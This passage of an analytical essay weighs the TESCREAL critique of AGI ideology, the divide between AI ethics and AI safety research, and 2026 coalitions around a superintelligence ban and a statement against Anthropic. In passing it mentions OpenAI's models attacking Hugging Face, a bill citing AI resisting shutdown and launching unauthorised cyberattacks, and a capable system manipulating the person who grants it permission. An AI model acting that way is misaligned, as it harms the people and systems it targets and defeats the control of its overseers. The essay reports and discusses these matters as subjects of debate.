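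This is a good argument, but a defined task doesn't make a tool safe. Globaia gives translation as an example of a defined task, yet translation software led Israeli police to arrest a man who had said good morning. A general system can also be safe to rely on when people can check each answer. Nobody had to test Claude on every possible theorem before trusting its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean checked the proof. The objection is strongest when the harm happens before anyone can check the answer, as when a chatbot gives medical advice to someone frightened and alone.

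The other three consequences are more familiar. General systems need enormous models and datasets, which bring the pollution and undocumented data that the stochastic parrots paper had warned about. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. The big companies' claims that their systems can do everything also draw money away from better tools. Investors abandoned Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models do badly in those languages.

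Gebru and Torres add that talk of thinking machines lets companies evade accountability for how they treat people, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour. They also say companies use the word "safety" to present themselves as humanity's guardians while selling unsafe products.

All four harms could happen without the ideology. A company that cared only about money would also build a single product for all its customers, hire cheap labour and call itself safe. So although the harms are good evidence against the companies, they are weak evidence about their motives.

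### Do the ideas drive the race?

Gebru and Torres have plenty of the documents and membership lists needed to support their historical claim about where the ideas came from. But a historian still has to choose where to begin. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with a desire for new capacities "as ancient as our species itself" and with burial rites. Effective altruism also has other roots, since it initially concentrated on global poverty.

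The causal claim that these ideas drive the race is much harder to establish. In *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, Torres says the race emerged from the movement. Showing that would require some idea of what would have happened without the movement. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the account is polemical and leaves out other strands of AI's history. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres replies by challenging "TESCREAL deniers like Seth Lazar" to explain how the race began without mentioning all seven ideologies, which Torres says can't be done.

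Perhaps a full history of the race to build AGI can't leave out the TESCREAL ideas, but that doesn't mean they drive it. Such a history would also have to mention video games, because the chips that train AI were first developed for them, and gamers aren't driving the race. The strands Lazar has in mind are real. In 1955, decades before the Extropians, researchers proposed machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Gebru herself said at the Truthdig event that Hinton and Bengio, whose work on neural networks made current AI possible, had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She described what followed as a merger between their field and the people who did. Torres half agrees that the acronym is polemical, and writes that calling it a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate".

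The claim that ideology drives the race to build AGI is fairly convincing about how the race started. DeepMind's founders were pursuing AGI when hardly any respectable investor would fund it, and they found investors who already believed in it. The claim is less convincing about why the race continues. Torres conceded in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", while insisting that the ideology matters just as much. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft then invested a reported $10 billion. Microsoft would still want a return on that investment even if everyone at these companies stopped believing in the Singularity. Governments have also joined in. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the United States under both Biden and Trump as the race's "chief enabler".

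### Is it eugenics?

The moral claim depends on what makes eugenics wrong. If "eugenics" means any attempt to improve human traits with technology, then transhumanism is eugenic by definition, and Torres points out that it is usually called "liberal eugenics". But that definition would also cover screening embryos for a fatal disease, so calling something eugenic in this sense is weak criticism.

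California's programme was monstrous because officials used force and because they ranked human beings by worth. The transhumanists of the second wave say they want enhancement to be a choice. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom anyway. That may be right, since parents might feel they had no real choice once other people's children were enhanced, but it is a prediction and needs its own argument. The charge of ranking people has better support, because Bostrom's email and the IQ score are the kind of evidence it requires. But they are evidence about Bostrom and whoever designed the score, and of little use in judging an engineer at OpenAI who has never heard of either.

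A bad origin also doesn't make a present belief false. Galton gave statistics the concept of correlation, and researchers who measure racial bias in AI routinely use it. Critics can use a belief's history to decide what to examine. A community that inherited a fascination with IQ may also have inherited assumptions about who has a high one, and Torres found some. But Julian Huxley's career has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, which depends on what AI can do and who controls it.

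### Two sides of one coin

Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen are the obvious hard case for the TESCREAL bundle because they disagree so sharply about AI development. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He wants governments to halt its development and be ready to bomb data centres that break the ban. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation. According to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, he thinks anyone who would slow it down has the blood of future generations on their hands. For a while he described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

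Gebru calls the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and Bender and Hanna take the same view of boosters and doomers in *The AI Con*. Both camps expect a godlike AI but disagree about whether it will be benevolent. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

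Torres has good evidence for this in Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky would like someone to build superintelligence once researchers know how to give it human values, and he has said that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun.

Brennan accepts part of this argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the best of the critical replies. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

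Describing Yudkowsky and the accelerationists as two sides of the same coin helps an outsider understand what they have in common, but it doesn't predict which policies they will support. Yudkowsky wants a ban on AI, while Andreessen wants hardly any rules. Torres sees only one significant difference between Yudkowsky and the accelerationists, which is that Yudkowsky insists on AI sharing human values. If Yudkowsky is right, human survival depends on that difference.

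The image of two sides of the same coin fits Musk much better. He signed the pause letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, about three months later, though Gebru put the gap at one day when she told the story that summer. She argues that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading AI company, and his record supports this fairly well.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

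Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats a loose set of conversations as a single ideology and assumes that anyone who holds one of the ideas holds the rest. Plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideas. Gebru and Torres grant the last point in their paper, where they write, in a passage Jaiswal quotes, that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews".

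Torres replies that the seven ideologies are distinct but close, like places on a wall map that look separate from right next to it but appear as one from across the room. Torres attributes the quarrels between their adherents to the narcissism of small differences.

Torres's definition of a TESCREAList has changed. In 2023, Torres defined the term in one passage as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and in another as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". Under the second definition, an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and posts on LessWrong would qualify. In a later essay, Torres limits the term to people who believe that we ought to create a posthuman species, adds that Gebru may see it differently, and says that some effective altruists don't qualify.

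The new definition answers Brennan, but it also excludes many people. One is Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Torres places among the "moderates" of the TESCREAL community. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building AGI or superintelligence and for building something else, which is close to what Gebru and Torres recommend. And if wanting posthumans is what matters, "transhumanist" already means that, as one reader told Torres.

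James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL argument a conspiracy theory. Torres answers that it describes which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview, and that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on it, relying on a handful of social media posts. Torres is right that the label doesn't fit, because a conspiracy requires secrecy and the grants, conferences and manifestos are public. Hughes and Sennesh's other objection is stronger. They argue that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing which Gebru and Torres ignore. Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a libertarian version of transhumanism, which seems to allow that left-wing transhumanists fall outside it.

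The dispute about longtermism is partly about expected value. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future digital people. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Torres fears that anyone who takes such calculations seriously could justify almost any harm to living people.

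Brennan replies that people work on AI because they think disaster is likely and close, and that hardly any do so for the sake of a minuscule probability. Even a 10% chance of extinction, an estimate Hubinger regards as too low, means an expected 800 million deaths among people already alive, and a person can worry about that without accepting longtermism.

Surveys could show how many people in AI hold these beliefs. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and one reader of the essay guessed that fewer than 20% of technology workers are, but neither cites a survey. A useful survey would avoid the labels, since Torres thinks many transhumanists don't call themselves that. It would ask company staff and safety researchers whether they want posthumans to exist, and whether they would do the same work if only people alive today mattered. If most safety researchers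 answered no to the first question and yes to the second, the TESCREAL account would be wrong about them, even if it were right about the companies' founders.

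## Whether the AI ethics and AI safety communities can work together

Researchers who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone can still support the same law. One who thinks the risk is zero and another who puts it at 10% could both support making companies disclose their training data, the first to look for racist text and the second to look for instructions on making pathogens. Their disagreement is an obstacle only when a policy makes sense under just one of the two estimates, as with a ban that governments would enforce by bombing data centres.

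Conflicts over whose harm to address first are harder to work around. The disclosure rule serves both researchers, but a grant that pays for only one project leaves the other unfunded. The distraction argument, that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of present harms, is about cases like the grant.

Conflicts over trust, about who funds research and who gets a hearing, do the most damage because they make people suspicious of offers to cooperate. An ethics researcher who accepts the TESCREAL account may see an invitation to a joint workshop as an attempt to gain respectability. Even so, people who distrust each other can cooperate as long as neither has to rely on the other, for example by testifying for the same bill on different days.

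### How far apart the research is

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how researchers in the two fields treat each other in their papers. They collected 3,555 papers, 1,775 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings, since 2018, of the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no comparable conference of its own, so the safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

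Each paper got two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly it takes up the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both. Counting 3 or more as high gives four modes:

| Mode | What it involves | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Refusing to deal with the substance of the other side's views | Low | Low | 3,373 |
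| Compartmentalized coexistence | Pursuing separate agendas and acknowledging the other side only in words | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Mapping disagreements openly while looking for work to do together | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |

Among the papers with full text available, 95.4% fall into the disengagement category. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers don't refer to the other field at all. Most of this is probably ordinary specialisation. The scores don't distinguish refusing to engage with the other field from writing about a separate topic. A paper on face recognition errors that never mentions superintelligence gets the lowest scores, and so does a paper on robot navigation that never mentions race.

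The language model GPT-6 Luna assigned the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If the model misclassified 1% of the disengaged papers, that would be 34 papers, more than the total number of confrontational ones.

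Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, while safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. But published papers are a poor measure of conflict between the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may miss discussion on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. Their sample also leaves out open letters, newsletters and podcasts, where the critics do much of their arguing.

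Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would be about half if the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had picked partners at random.

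But another 2,328 authors, 51% of the total, count as mixed because their papers match keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which combine to 83.1% if there are only two groups. This suggests the calculation either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each to a side, which would make the two communities look more separate than they are.

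Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random. This is better evidence of distance between the communities than their reliance on a few well-connected people. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. (The abstract refers to a small share of papers, but the results count authors.) However, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the chains under random labels, so most of this reliance comes from having a few very prolific authors and would exist without any divide.

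Some of the distance between the two communities has mundane causes. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects. Technical researchers valued such research less and collaborated less across disciplines. The main obstacles to research with human subjects were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so researchers elsewhere may be even less inclined to collaborate.

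### Problems in common

The two fields already study many of the same things. Researchers in both want to know why a model gave a particular answer. An ethics researcher may want this so that someone refused a loan by a bank can contest the decision, and a safety researcher so that people can catch a model that is deceiving them. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, researchers in both fields also worry about benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, secrecy about training data, and weak governance.

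Researchers in each field study subjects that those in the other rarely study. Ethics researchers do almost all the work on racial disparity, facial recognition and the management of workers by algorithm, while safety researchers study self-improving agents, hidden backdoors in models and collusion between AI systems.

AI ethics and AI safety overlap most directly on whose values a model should follow, and hardly at all on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers is about making models robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. This lack of overlap is a loss because a safeguard against one harm can cause another. For example, some methods for reducing toxic speech bias models against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields jointly study how their safeguards interact and who bears the harm.

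Kasirzadeh has also suggested a way to connect the two fields' fears. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

Voice cloning shows how harms might build up. A fraudster uses AI to imitate a pensioner's grandson in trouble, and the pensioner sends money. After enough of these frauds, people stop trusting recordings. A minister taped taking a bribe can then call the tape a fake and stay in office. Other officials notice, corruption spreads, and people stop believing the government. When the government warns of a real epidemic, half the country ignores the warning.

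Any of these steps might not happen. If each of the four steps after the frauds has an even chance of following the one before, the whole chain has about a 6% chance of happening. At that probability, it is unlikely but still a serious risk. Watermarks on synthetic media, which both the pause letter and its critics called for, might stop the chain near the start.

The epidemic is still a long way from causing human extinction, and one could link almost any harm to a catastrophe with enough intermediate steps. Kasirzadeh's idea is most useful for giving safety researchers a reason to care about fraud. Ethics researchers don't need that reason, and those who share Whittaker's complaint about whose harms count may dislike it because it treats the pensioner's loss as an early stage of collapse.

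In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues reach a conclusion that safety researchers can share without any theory of existential risk. They rank AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, by how much control the user gives up. The ranking runs from programs in which the model's output doesn't affect the next step to those in which the model writes and runs its own code without the user's approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

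This argument would work just as well if language models were stochastic parrots. It also supports restrictions that anyone afraid of losing control of AI would want. OpenAI's models later attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell had worked on the paper. The agreement is only partial. A very capable system that asked permission for everything might satisfy Mitchell and colleagues, but it would still worry a safety researcher who thought it could manipulate the person giving permission.

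### What cooperation could cost the critics

The pause letter had already cited the critics in support of a claim they reject. Joint letters could misrepresent the critics' views more widely, because a reader who sees Bender's name next to Tegmark's will probably assume that Bender now takes the risk of extinction seriously.

Safety organisations could also co-opt the critics' work by taking up their topics while ignoring their demands. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one community may use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. The fear is reasonable, because the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study rarely mention race.

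Public opinion research gives safety organisations a motive to campaign on issues other than existential risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to create political demand for measures against AI risks.

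Talk of extinction can still persuade people who come to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion. But an audience that starts at 50% is unusual, and the survey did not measure what people did afterward.

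If concerns about jobs and children move people, ethics researchers have a lot to offer a coalition and can ask for a lot in return. They should probably ask early, because an organisation that campaigns on children's safety because the message works has little reason to continue once it has its law on superintelligence. One way to detect absorption is to check whether the law would help the people in the campaign's leaflets. A campaign about children would pass this test if it led to rules for chatbots, but not if it led only to licences for training large models.

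Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to study shared problems and leave aside funding and lobbying, which they say may be the main drivers of radical confrontation. This is a large omission because conflicts over trust are often about money. Kasirzadeh works at Google DeepMind and had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive co-founded. Critics who distrust the industry will notice these ties, though the ties don't make the counts wrong.

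### The bill to ban superintelligence

In 2026, groups with very different fears about AI started working together. Three labour organisations (the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA) endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development.

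A harder test came on 23 September, when Sanders and Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in Congress.

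Bender and Hanna had rejected this kind of alliance before the bill appeared. In a newsletter six days earlier, Bender and colleagues complained of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", a reference to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and of policymakers falling for what is "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". Bender and Hanna returned to the subject after the November elections in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They faulted leading Democrats for responding to voters' rejection of data centres by courting the industry and "AI safety" grifters.

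The complaint about Big Tech's narrative applies poorly to Sanders and Casar's bill. Altman, Amodei and Musk had been calling for more government oversight, but the bill would ban what their companies are trying to build. It would also replace voluntary promises with law, as Gebru has demanded. Its first definition covers many of the unscoped systems that Gebru and Torres oppose, but may be too broad. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors' own account implies that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

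The critics' objection about priorities is stronger. In their summary, Sanders and Casar give two examples of dangerous capabilities, resisting shutdown and unauthorised cyberattacks, but don't mention discrimination, working conditions or training data. An ethics researcher could support the bill and ask for amendments on all three. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might still refuse to support it, because campaigning for the ban would mean telling the public that the danger is real.

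### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic, on 18 November 2026, ahead of the company's stock market listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests.

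In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisers fairly describe the signers as a rare coalition. They include Tegmark and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that they also include Guillaume Verdon, who promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos.

Torres was among the signers listed on the day of the launch, but the other five critics at the centre of this dispute (Gebru, Bender, Mitchell, Whittaker and Hanna) were not. Rumman Chowdhury, another prominent AI ethics researcher, also signed.

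Torres is a surprising ally for the Center for AI Safety. Torres has now signed a statement alongside Soares, Verdon and Aguirre, who all belong to movements Torres has attacked for years. Two months before signing, Torres attributed the publicity around Coxon's resignation to an apparently coordinated effort among "TESCREAL folks" (*AI Safety, Explained*, 2026).

The statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so people can sign without believing the warning. Soares can sign because he thinks Anthropic may build something that kills everyone, and Torres can sign in the belief that the company's safety branding misleads the public. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, such as Verdon, can sign because Anthropic lobbies for regulation. None of them has to trust the others or agree on a remedy, since the statement doesn't propose a law. If they tried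 to write a law together, Soares would want a halt and Verdon would want hardly any rules.

The other five may have declined to sign, or the organisers may never have asked them. A demand for auditors whom AI companies neither choose nor pay would be a better test of whether they will cooperate. Gebru objects to companies policing themselves, and some of the safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample already call for audit standards independent of the audited firms. People could support that demand without saying how likely they think extinction is, and the auditors could look for discrimination as well as for models that resist shutdown.
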